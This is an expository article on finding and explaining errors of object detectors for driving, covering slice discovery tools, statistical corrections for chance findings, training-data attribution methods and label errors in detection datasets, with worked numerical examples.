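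Six engineers who work on driver assistance tried VISLIX on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. The car detector had made 186 false alarms and 209 misses, which the tool sorted into 13 slices. One slice consisted of airport scenes, and another, with a precision of 0.12, contained motorcycles that the detector mistook for cars. An engineer also noticed a dense cluster of people with horses that the algorithm had not reported as a separate slice.

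The written explanations were less reliable than the clusters. For one group of dog errors, the explanation was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of the dog, but more likely these objects hid part of it. The explanation for a group of very small chairs cited fabrics and wigs but not size. An engineer who acted on the first explanation would collect pictures of towels, when pictures of half-hidden dogs would be more useful.

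Other methods cluster errors by the training examples that influenced them, which requires tracing a prediction back to the training data.

### Describing the images first

Clusters have to be interpreted, and the interpretation can be wrong. In a second group of methods, a model therefore first labels every image or object with properties. An algorithm then searches for combinations of these properties with many errors, so every slice it finds already has a description.

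*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes the properties from a description of the ODD. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and occlusion. CLIP assigns most of the values from a cropped image of each pedestrian. The search algorithm SliceLine then ranks groups of pedestrians that share one or two of these values by error rate and group size.

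CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually blur the difference between groups. If C means that CLIP assigns a property, and p and q are the shares of correct answers among its "yes" and "no" labels, the true error rate of the slice is

true rate = [q × rate(C) − (1 − p) × rate(not C)] / (p + q − 1)

Suppose CLIP is right about 80% of the pedestrians it labels "dark clothing" and 90% of those it labels otherwise, and the detector misses 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The corrected miss rate for dark clothing is (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.10) / 0.7, or about 23%. The formula assumes that the detector misses correctly and incorrectly labeled pedestrians equally often. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. Blur, for instance, may make a pedestrian harder for CLIP to label and for the detector to find.

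They used this method to examine three published models on street and railway images, after removing small pedestrians. For a detector on BDD100K, the worst of the top five slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, compared with an average of about 6%. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the slices for both BDD100K and Cityscapes, another street dataset. On the railway images, the weakness was related to age, and the corrected error rate reached 100% in a slice with 8% of the pedestrians. But when people checked a sample of those railway pedestrians, only 42% of the ones CLIP had labelled "young" were young, so the 100% figure is not very reliable if the slice depends on that label.

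The same paper shows how a cluster can be too broad to be useful. Its test model had to recognise people in 202,599 portraits of celebrities and failed on about 6%, often when the person wore a hat. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the failures and had a very general description. With perfect labels, SliceLine's top result was "woman wearing a hat", a group of 2,947 portraits with an error rate of 69%. However, this kind of search can only find groups defined by properties on its list. Gannamaneni and colleagues left out false alarms because the list would have to cover almost everything a detector might mistake for a pedestrian.

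*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to list properties of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images from the dataset. The number of possible slices grows quickly as properties are combined. Ten properties with four values each give 40 slices with one property, 720 with two and 7,680 with three. To limit the search, *HiBug2* drops every slice with fewer than ten members, along with all its subdivisions, since adding a condition can never make a slice larger. It also drops a slice if the tested model does better there than in the broader slice it came from. Chen and colleagues report about 500 weak slices for CLIP itself.

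Lists of properties are poorly suited to describing relations between objects. "Bicycle" plus "partly hidden" does not express "bicycle partly hidden by a person". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an Apple method called SliceLens in an earlier version, uses full sentences instead. A language model writes the hypotheses, and a second model that can process images scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each one. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

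Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark for scenes with many objects. Three researchers studied the errors of several models on more than 12,000 images and defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for outlining objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these slices. For the detection slices, 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2. A language model judged 74% of the 102 slices GH-ESD proposed to be relevant to a known weakness, compared with 36% of the 3,666 HiBug2 proposed.

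Real data would probably be harder, because the benchmark replaces every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, which removes all unrelated errors. The check on hypotheses is also more lenient than it looks. It measures the trend in many overlapping windows of objects and keeps the steepest, which makes a slope more likely to appear by chance.

### Convincing slices that are wrong

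Planted slices and expert definitions show whether an algorithm finds a known weakness. In practice, an engineer looks at a group of images, forms an idea about the model and acts on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often that idea is correct.

Their model named the kinds of object in everyday photographs from COCO. They ran Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, on images of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took 20 groups of images, called slices, from each algorithm. For comparison, they drew 20 more groups at random from the images in which the model had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students with some experience in machine learning each saw 12 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing how each group was made. For each group, the students described where the model seemed to do badly and marked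 the images that fitted the description.

This produced 180 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 images for each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general. They found enough images to judge 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
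|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant. Even so, more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong.

The algorithms' slices looked more coherent than random groups. On average, about 13 of the 20 images in a slice fitted the student's description, compared with 9 in a random group. Yet the number of fitting images had no significant association with whether the hypothesis was correct, so students could not have identified the correct hypotheses by checking the images more carefully. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, practically the same as the 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. The students also disagreed with each other, and the three who saw each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

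A perfectly coherent slice can still mislead. Suppose a test set has 1,000 giraffes, 200 of them behind fences, and the model misses 20% of the giraffes with or without a fence. It then misses 40 giraffes behind fences. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors can fill a slice of 20 entirely from those 40. Every image in the slice is an error and shows a fence, even though fences don't affect the model's miss rate. The person looking at the slice doesn't see the 160 giraffes behind fences that the model recognised.

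Something similar may have happened with VISLIX. One engineer suspected that snow was a problem for the car detector, searched for "Car in the snow weather" and moved a slider until the result contained 5 false alarms and 8 misses. Recall in this slice was 0.27, compared with 0.78 for the detector overall. But the tool searches written explanations, which only errors have. Hits are added afterwards if they are close enough to the errors in the embedding, and here only three were. Snow may well be hard for the detector, but to find out, the engineer would have to collect all the snowy cars and then count how many the detector missed.

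### Weak slices by chance

Even when a slice contains every object that fits its description, its error rate can be high by luck. Suppose that a pedestrian detector misses exactly 10% of pedestrians under all conditions, so it has no weak slice at all. An engineer divides the test data into 200 slices of 50 pedestrians each. A typical slice has about 5 misses, but the number varies. The probability that a slice has 10 or more is

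P(X ≥ 10) = Σ (from k = 10 to 50) C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k) ≈ 0.025

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k pedestrians out of 50. Over 200 slices, this gives 200 × 0.025, or about five slices with a miss rate of 20% or more. The probability that at least one such slice turns up is over 99%. A tool that ranks slices by miss rate will put these five at the top, and each comes with a description that sounds like a cause, such as "wet road, person with umbrella".

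Smaller slices are more likely to show a high miss rate by chance. A slice of ten pedestrians, the minimum size in HiBug2, has a 26% chance of showing at least twice the true miss rate. Real data varies more by chance than this calculation allows, because test images often come from the same recordings. If a detector misses the same pedestrian in 15 successive images, a slice can contain 15 misses from a single event.

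One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each slice. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted probability of a false alarm by the number of slices. To keep the risk of one or more false discoveries below 5% with 200 slices, each slice's p-value must be below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. For a slice of 50 pedestrians, this means at least 15 misses, or 30%. The five lucky slices would very probably fail this test, but so would most real weaknesses. A slice in which the detector truly misses 20% of pedestrians, twice the normal rate, would reach 15 misses only about 6% of the time.

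### Testing a slice on fresh data

The usual way out is to search on one part of the data and test on another. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns audits of language models, accepts slice discovery tools as a source of candidates on the condition that the validation stays separate from the search. For a detector, the procedure could look like this:

1. Divide the recordings into a search set and a test set. Each drive goes entirely into one of them, so that the same pedestrian cannot appear in both.
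2. Search for weak slices in the search set and write each hypothesis as a rule that a labeller can apply without seeing the model's output, such as "at least half of the body hidden by a parked car".
3. Find all objects in the test set that fit the rule, including those the model detected, and count the misses.
4. Report the miss rate with an interval that allows for the number of hypotheses tested.

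The correction is now much milder because it has to cover only the hypotheses that reach the test set. If the engineer takes the five most suspicious slices from the search, each must pass a threshold of 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. With 50 fresh pedestrians per slice, a slice needs at least 11 misses to pass, and one with a true miss rate of 20% does so about 42% of the time. With 200 fresh pedestrians, it needs at least 31 misses, and the same slice passes about 96% of the time.

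Suppose the detector misses 36 of the 200, or 18%. A 99% interval, which keeps the overall risk of a false finding across five hypotheses at about 5%, runs from roughly 12% to 26%. The engineer can conclude that the slice's miss rate is above the 10% average, but it could be only slightly higher or more than double. The first search may have suggested 30%. A lower rate on fresh data is normal, since the search picks slices where the detector is weak and chance also raised the miss rate.

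*Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), from medical statistics, notes that splitting the data needs no special assumptions but leaves less for each step, so some real differences go unnoticed. This problem is worst for rare conditions. If a test set has 60 people in wheelchairs, half of them may be too few to find a weakness and the other half too few to confirm it. It is then better to record or stage more scenes with wheelchairs after the search suggests a weakness.

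*SubROC* (2025) automates the procedure for classifiers. It searches one half of the data for slices, then draws 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance as each slice from the other half and counts how many have a score as extreme as the slice's. Matching the size accounts for the greater random variation in small slices' scores. SubROC then corrects for the number of slices by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported.

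The simplest method of this kind, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m slices by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the slice were no different from the rest. It then finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and reports the first k slices. With 200 slices, the first threshold is the same 0.00025 as under Bonferroni, but the tenth is 0.0025, so the method becomes more generous when many slices look weak. In exchange, about one in twenty reported slices may be false. Slices also overlap, since "night" contains "night and rain", and SubROC therefore uses a stricter version that remains valid when the results depend on each other.

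The right correction depends on how the result will be used. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial for clinical trials, recommends controlling the false discovery rate when researchers explore many candidates, and the risk of any false finding when they want to confirm a claim. The same distinction suits perception. A team deciding which scenes to record next can accept one wasted trip in twenty. The claim in a safety case that heavy occlusion is the detector's only weak condition needs the stricter standard. Even that standard is not enough to support the claim, because a slice may miss the threshold simply because it contains too few objects.

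Neither correction helps with a condition that is missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test set limits every search of this kind, and that no automatically written list of hypotheses is sure to be complete. If nobody in the recordings uses a wheelchair, the detector can pass on all 200 slices and still miss every wheelchair user once it is deployed.

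## Can an error be traced to the training data that caused it?

Suppose a team has confirmed on fresh data that its detector often misses pedestrians behind parked cars, and now wants to know which training images caused the error. The team can use its stored pairs of predictions and labels to find the test images in which the detector missed someone. But no record links those misses to particular training images, because every training image adjusts the same millions of parameters. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. *MAGIC* (2025) defines the task as predicting how a model will behave from the choice of its training data.

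### Similar training images

The simplest method is to search for training images that resemble the failure. The engineer cuts out the missed pedestrian, converts the cut-out into an embedding, does the same for every labelled object in the training data, and lists the 50 nearest objects. If only two of them show a person behind a car, the detector may have seen too few such cases. If many are labelled "cyclist", the labels may be wrong. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar search on the labels of VOC2012 and KITTI. The search reliably exposed wrong classes but had difficulty with misplaced boxes, probably because a slightly shifted cut-out looks much the same.

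The training images most similar to an input may not be the ones that shaped the model's prediction. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a CLIP model on COCO photographs and their captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples, under 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model ten times. Removing the examples chosen by TRAK, their attribution method, lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 when they removed the nearest neighbours.

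### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 80s. It estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example were missing. Measuring this directly would take one retraining per training image. The influence function needs only the finished model:

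change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H turns it into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. The gradient for the test example then converts this parameter change into a change in test loss. A positive result means that z was helping, since the test loss rises without it, and a negative result means that z was doing harm.

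Suppose a system estimates a pedestrian's distance from the height of her bounding box in the image, assuming that everyone is θ metres tall. It learns θ from nine adults of 1.8 metres and one child of 1.2 metres by minimizing the loss ½(θ − height)², which gives the average height, 1.74 metres. If another child of 1.2 metres is 20 metres away, the system estimates her distance as 29 metres.

The gradient for each person is θ − height, which is 0.54 for both children and −0.06 for each adult. The second derivative of this loss is 1, so H = 1. The formula gives:

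| Training example removed | Estimated change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The child | 0.1 × 0.54 × 0.54 = +0.029 | +0.034 |
| One adult | 0.1 × 0.54 × (−0.06) = −0.0032 | −0.0036 |

The child example in the training data helped, and each adult example did a little harm. The estimates are slightly too small because the formula calculates the effect of a tiny reduction in an example's weight and assumes that larger reductions have proportionally larger effects.

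For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient step by step. They checked the method on a digit classifier with 2,616 parameters, removing each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and retraining from the existing parameters. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. They also found that an influential training image can look very different from the test image. In a network trained to tell dogs from fish, one of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish was a photograph of a dog.

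### TracIn and TRAK

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training process. Their method is called TracIn. In the simplest form of training, a step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). The test loss therefore changes by about −η∇L(z_test)·∇L(z), and as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a positive product of the two gradients means that the step reduced it. TracIn adds up these products over versions of the model saved during training, called checkpoints:

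TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ over checkpoints c of η_c × ∇L(z_test, θ_c) · ∇L(z, θ_c)

The sum misses whatever happened between checkpoints. The derivation also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this would be far too slow in practice.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, so that each example's gradient takes the place of its features.
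2. Compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar they are to each other.
3. Apply a known formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero.

To evaluate attribution methods, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of the training set and tested how well each method's scores predicted the models' outputs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, TRAK's rank correlation was about 0.36 in its best setting, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This is modest, but better than the older methods. They also compared the scores with those of a method that needs much more computation because it trains tens of thousands of models. TRAK's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with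 that method's, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that TRAK's linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can hide the influential examples. The paper's proof covers only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that TRAK gives informative scores even for a network with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing, so part of the score must reflect the images and the network's design.

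### Errors with a shared training cause

Tracing 200 misses separately gives an engineer 200 lists of training images, when a few shared causes would be more useful. InfEmbed, the method in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023), groups errors influenced by the same training examples. It compresses each example's gradient into an influence embedding of 100 numbers, so that the dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the test examples by their embeddings. For each group with many errors, InfEmbed lists the "opponents", the training examples that most increased the group's loss.

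InfEmbed found 25 groups of images that an ImageNet classifier often got wrong. The classifier's accuracy across these groups was 35%, compared with 69% overall. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed the classifier's predictions for this group all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A search by subject would probably not have grouped these images together.

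On Domino's benchmark of planted weaknesses, 65% of InfEmbed's ten top-ranked images belonged to the planted slice for rare photographs, compared with 40% of Domino's. InfEmbed did worse than Domino in one of the nine settings, which used brain activity recordings with wrong labels. On a second benchmark, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best earlier method, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

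Wang and colleagues also tested whether the opponents reveal a planted cause. They added a mark, such as a tag or a stripe, to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test images unmarked. The model then failed on that age group, and about 80% of the opponents carried the mark. This is encouraging, because training images of the correct class normally help. But every training image from that age group had the mark, so the test can't show whether the method found the mark or just the age group. In practice, a person also has to work out which feature of the opponents matters.

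### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang's good result came from a very small network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison with larger ones. On handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.95 for the small network and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. The correlation also varied by test image. For the 18-layer version on CIFAR-10, it was 0.64 for the image with the highest loss and 0.25 for one with a median loss. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation for another small network fell from 0.83 to 0.18. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15 for both test images tried. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already argued that a small change to the test image can alter the scores, especially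 when the input is large.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions accurately estimate something other than retraining. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, but the formula starts from the finished model.
- Engineers add a damping term so that H can be inverted, and this keeps the parameters close to where they were.
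- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training longer.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The calculation with H⁻¹ is approximate.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, in which the finished model fits one example less well while its other predictions and its parameters change as little as possible. For a 20-layer network, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with full retraining and 0.81 with the new target. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that the estimates hold for a short period of further training and then become less accurate.

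This reply supports using the method for some purposes, such as ranking suspicious training examples for a person to check, but it doesn't help much with claims about cause. An engineer who says that certain images made the detector miss pedestrians normally means that a detector trained without those images would miss fewer pedestrians, and the estimates predict that change poorly.

Retraining is an unreliable benchmark too. The random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the images, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Park and colleagues note that training data can't, by definition, explain these differences, which is why TRAK averages over several models. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size can mask the effect of removing a single image out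 of 1.2 million, so they suggest removing groups of images instead.

### Detectors and recent tests

Most of these experiments used classifiers. With a detector, the engineer also has to decide what to explain, because the loss for a whole street scene covers both the pedestrian the detector missed and those it found. The engineer can either isolate the part of the loss due to the missed pedestrian or use the confidence of the best box that the threshold discarded. Similarly, a score for a whole training image doesn't show which of its objects mattered.

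Some of the most careful recent tests come from language models, where researchers can remove every sentence with a given property. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on all their text and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences were the likely cause, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highly. With the best method for each pattern, 30% to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were among those removed. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. A plain word search perfectly identified the pattern on which the best attribution method reached 30%.

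Many of the other top-ranked sentences were more loosely related to the answer. For facts that link two names, such as a city and its country, 66% of the top ten sentences for one model mentioned only one of the names and 19% mentioned both. The equivalent for a detector would be a list of images that mostly show either a pedestrian or a parked car, with few showing a pedestrian behind a parked car.

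A training example can contribute to an error even if it seems only loosely related to it. In a test on a language model, Park and colleagues removed the training texts that stated certain facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by 12%. When they instead removed the texts selected by TRAK, an attribution method, accuracy fell by 34%. The model may have combined information from several other texts or learned from sentences with a similar structure. An engineer who rejects an attributed image because it doesn't look like the failure could therefore be rejecting an actual cause.

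More elaborate methods don't always find more errors in the training data. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) recorded gradients during training, which added only 2.6% to the training time of a language model with a billion parameters. But attribution by gradients was no better at finding planted triggers and wrong labels than similarity search or ranking examples by gradient size alone.

### Retraining as a causal test

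An attribution score is therefore a reason to run an experiment. Suppose the scores for missed pedestrians behind parked cars point to 400 training images of parked cars with nobody near them. The team trains five detectors on all the data, five without these images, and five without 400 others chosen at random. It then measures the miss rate on occluded pedestrians from new recordings, which played no part in finding the failure or the suspects. The results might be:

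| Training data | Miss rate with each of five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 28%, 31%, 26%, 30%, 30% | 29% |
| Without the 400 suspects | 25%, 22%, 26%, 24%, 23% | 24% |
| Without 400 random images | 29%, 27%, 31%, 28%, 30% | 29% |

Removing the suspect images lowers the miss rate by five percentage points more than removing random images, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 7.3 points. With one seed each, the team could have seen a difference anywhere between one and nine points. The interval covers only random variation between training runs. All the detectors are tested on the same pedestrians, so the team also needs enough pedestrians for the result to generalise. It should count false alarms as well, since removing images of parked cars with nobody near them may make the detector report pedestrians who aren't there.

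If removing the suspected images doesn't change the miss rate, they may still have contributed to the error. Driving data contains long runs of nearly identical images, so the model can learn the same thing from those that remain. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing the sentences behind individual facts lowered overall accuracy on the facts by less than four percentage points. Redundancy also complicates attribution methods, because each of 100 near-copies can have almost no influence alone even when the group has a lot. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) therefore scores whole groups by how much more uncertain the model becomes without them.

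### Missing examples

Removing training examples can't identify the cause of an error when the cause is missing data. In the height example, suppose the training set contains only the nine adults. Then θ is 1.8, and the loss on the test child rises from 0.146 to 0.18. The model fits every adult perfectly, so every training gradient and influence score is zero, and the method attributes none of the error to any training example.

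In real data the scores are rarely all zero, but they still can't identify examples missing from the training set. When a model has reached the minimum of its training loss, the training gradients cancel out, so the influence scores for any test example add up to zero and show only how the existing examples offset one another. If a detector was trained without images of wheelchair users, influence scores will still produce a list of the ten most influential training images, perhaps of cyclists and pushchairs, but removing those images would not enable the detector to recognise a wheelchair.

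Koh and Liang tested a similar case with a model that used hospital records to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted. The training data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then made many mistakes on children in the test set. For one such mistake, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. These scores would lead an engineer to the right group of patients, but the 20 deleted records that caused the mistake had no scores. If all 24 children had been missing, there would have been no children to flag.

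The same gap affects decisions about what data to collect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones it should see next. To test whether a lack of images with wheelchair users caused the failure, the team has to add 400 such images in one set of training runs and 400 ordinary street images in another, again with several seeds. If only the first set makes the model miss fewer wheelchair users it wasn't trained on, the lack of such images was at least part of the cause.

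## What happens when the ground truth is wrong?

Error lists, slices and attribution scores all start from disagreements between the model and the labels, and they treat each disagreement as the model's mistake. Sometimes the mistake is in the label. Label errors come in four kinds, and each distorts the comparison differently:

- A missing label hides a miss if the model also overlooks the object. If the model finds it, the correct box counts as a false alarm.
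- A spurious label marks an object that isn't there, so a model that rightly draws no box gets a miss.
- A misplaced label can turn a good box into a false alarm plus a miss.
- A wrong class does the same when the program pairs boxes only within a class.

Some of these errors start in the sensor data, before anyone draws a box. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes and listed 18 recurring problems. One is poor synchronisation between sensors, which makes the same object appear in different places. Motion has a similar effect, because a lidar typically takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 20 metres per second moves two metres in that time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations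 for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found systematic errors in the boxes of moving objects in two public driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes.

### Cases with no single right answer

*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, including someone pushing a bicycle. The rule also settles how to label a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, but only if the image shows the cyclist's feet. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people, instead counts cyclists among its targets and leaves ambiguous cases out of the score.

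Heavy occlusion, blur and distance cause a different difficulty, because the image may not contain enough information to decide whether it shows a person at all. Schwirten and colleagues measure this from the answers of several annotators to the question "Is this a human being?":

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × |2y − 1|

Here u is the share of annotators who can't tell, and y is the share of "yes" among the rest. If six of eleven annotators answer yes, three answer no and two can't tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.82 × 0.33, or 0.73. The ambiguity is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer.

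They then removed the training examples with an ambiguity of at least 0.65, using a model to estimate the annotators' answers. The resulting pedestrian detector had higher precision and slightly lower recall, but it did worse on heavily occluded people, who made up many of the removed examples. Removing ambiguous cases from the test set improved every score for both detectors. Such filtering is a poor choice for a safety test, because a pedestrian behind a parked car is there even if eleven people looking at one image can't agree on it.

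### How many labels are wrong?

The best-known early count of label errors in classification is from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The researchers used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, six of images, three of text and one of audio, and showed each flagged example they checked to five people. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and about 6% for ImageNet. Experts then reviewed a sample of the ImageNet labels that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. That puts the ImageNet total nearer 20%, although more than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were images for which two labels were correct.

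In detection datasets, annotators can also overlook an object entirely. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four datasets. Annotators marked every object they could find, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each. The table gives the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of original labels. The first figure in each cell covers all objects whose class had a probability of at least 0.5 according to the annotators, and the second covers only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8.

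| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| COCO | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main problem. This holds across all objects, but misplaced boxes are more common among the larger and clearer ones in three of the four datasets. The very high figures for KITTI and COCO also include objects that the original annotators deliberately left out, in "don't care" regions or within groups.

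An earlier paper by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, looked only at pedestrians, in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. It found 97 pedestrians without a label and 109 with a badly placed one, counting only clearly recognisable pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions.

### A good score with a bad error list

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrian labels, of which 50 are spurious. The model misses 100 of the 9,950 correctly labeled pedestrians and draws no box at the 50 spurious labels. Annotators also overlooked another 100 pedestrians, and the model misses 60 of them.

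| | Number | Without a box from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians with a label | 9,950 | 100 |
| Spurious labels | 50 | 50 |
| Real pedestrians without a label | 100 | 60 |

The evaluation program counts 150 misses among 10,000 labels, a miss rate of 1.5%. The true miss rate is 160 out of 10,050, or 1.6%. The two rates are close because the two kinds of label error nearly cancel out.

The list of misses is much less accurate. A third of its 150 entries are not misses, and 60 of the 160 real misses are not on it. The model also correctly detected 40 unlabelled pedestrians, which are listed as false alarms. An engineer looking for failure modes may therefore find a pattern in the annotators' mistakes. If the 60 unlisted misses are mostly people in dark clothing at night, a search for weak slices will not find them, because it covers only labelled objects.

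Spurious labels account for a larger share of apparent misses as detectors improve. If a better model misses only 10 of the 9,950 real pedestrians with labels and still detects nothing at the 50 spurious labels, its list of misses has 60 entries, of which 50 are false.

### How tools find suspect labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so most tools run a trained detector on the labelled images and rank the labels by how strongly its predictions conflict with them. The detector should not have trained on the images it is checking. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) therefore trains five copies of the detector, each without a different fifth of the data, and checks each fifth with the copy that did not train on it.

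FiftyOne gives each label a "mistakenness" score for its class and another for its position. As Voxel51's *Finding Detection Mistakes with FiftyOne* explains, it also flags places where a confident prediction has no matching label, since a label may be missing, and flags some labels with no matching prediction as possibly spurious. The quality of these suggestions depends on the detector, and a newer one easily found a snowboard labelled as skis.

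ObjectLab calculates similar scores for missing, misplaced and wrongly classified labels and combines them into one score per image. It has no score for spurious labels. If no predicted box of the same class overlaps a label, ObjectLab treats the label as well placed, so the 50 spurious labels in the example would pass the check.

Confident learning, the method that Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used to flag labels, deals with wrong classes. As Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe it, the method sets a separate threshold for each class, because a model may be more confident about some classes than others:

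threshold for class j = average predicted probability of j among the examples labelled j

An example labelled i counts as a probable j if its predicted probability for j reaches the threshold for j. If several classes qualify, the method chooses the most probable one. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for pedestrians and 0.6 for cyclists. An object labelled "pedestrian" is suspect if the model gives it a 65% probability of being a cyclist, but an object labelled "cyclist" with a 65% probability of being a pedestrian is not. By counting such cases, the method estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, and it flags the corresponding number of labels. It assumes the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the image. This is doubtful in street scenes, since annotators are more likely to misjudge a distant cyclist than a near one.

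Loss inspection uses a detector's training loss to flag labels that may be wrong. For a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, the method adds up the class and position losses from both stages. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) developed it on artificial errors. In tests on real errors, up to 71.5% of the labels it flagged in public test sets were wrong, as were 97% of those it flagged in a company's own dataset.

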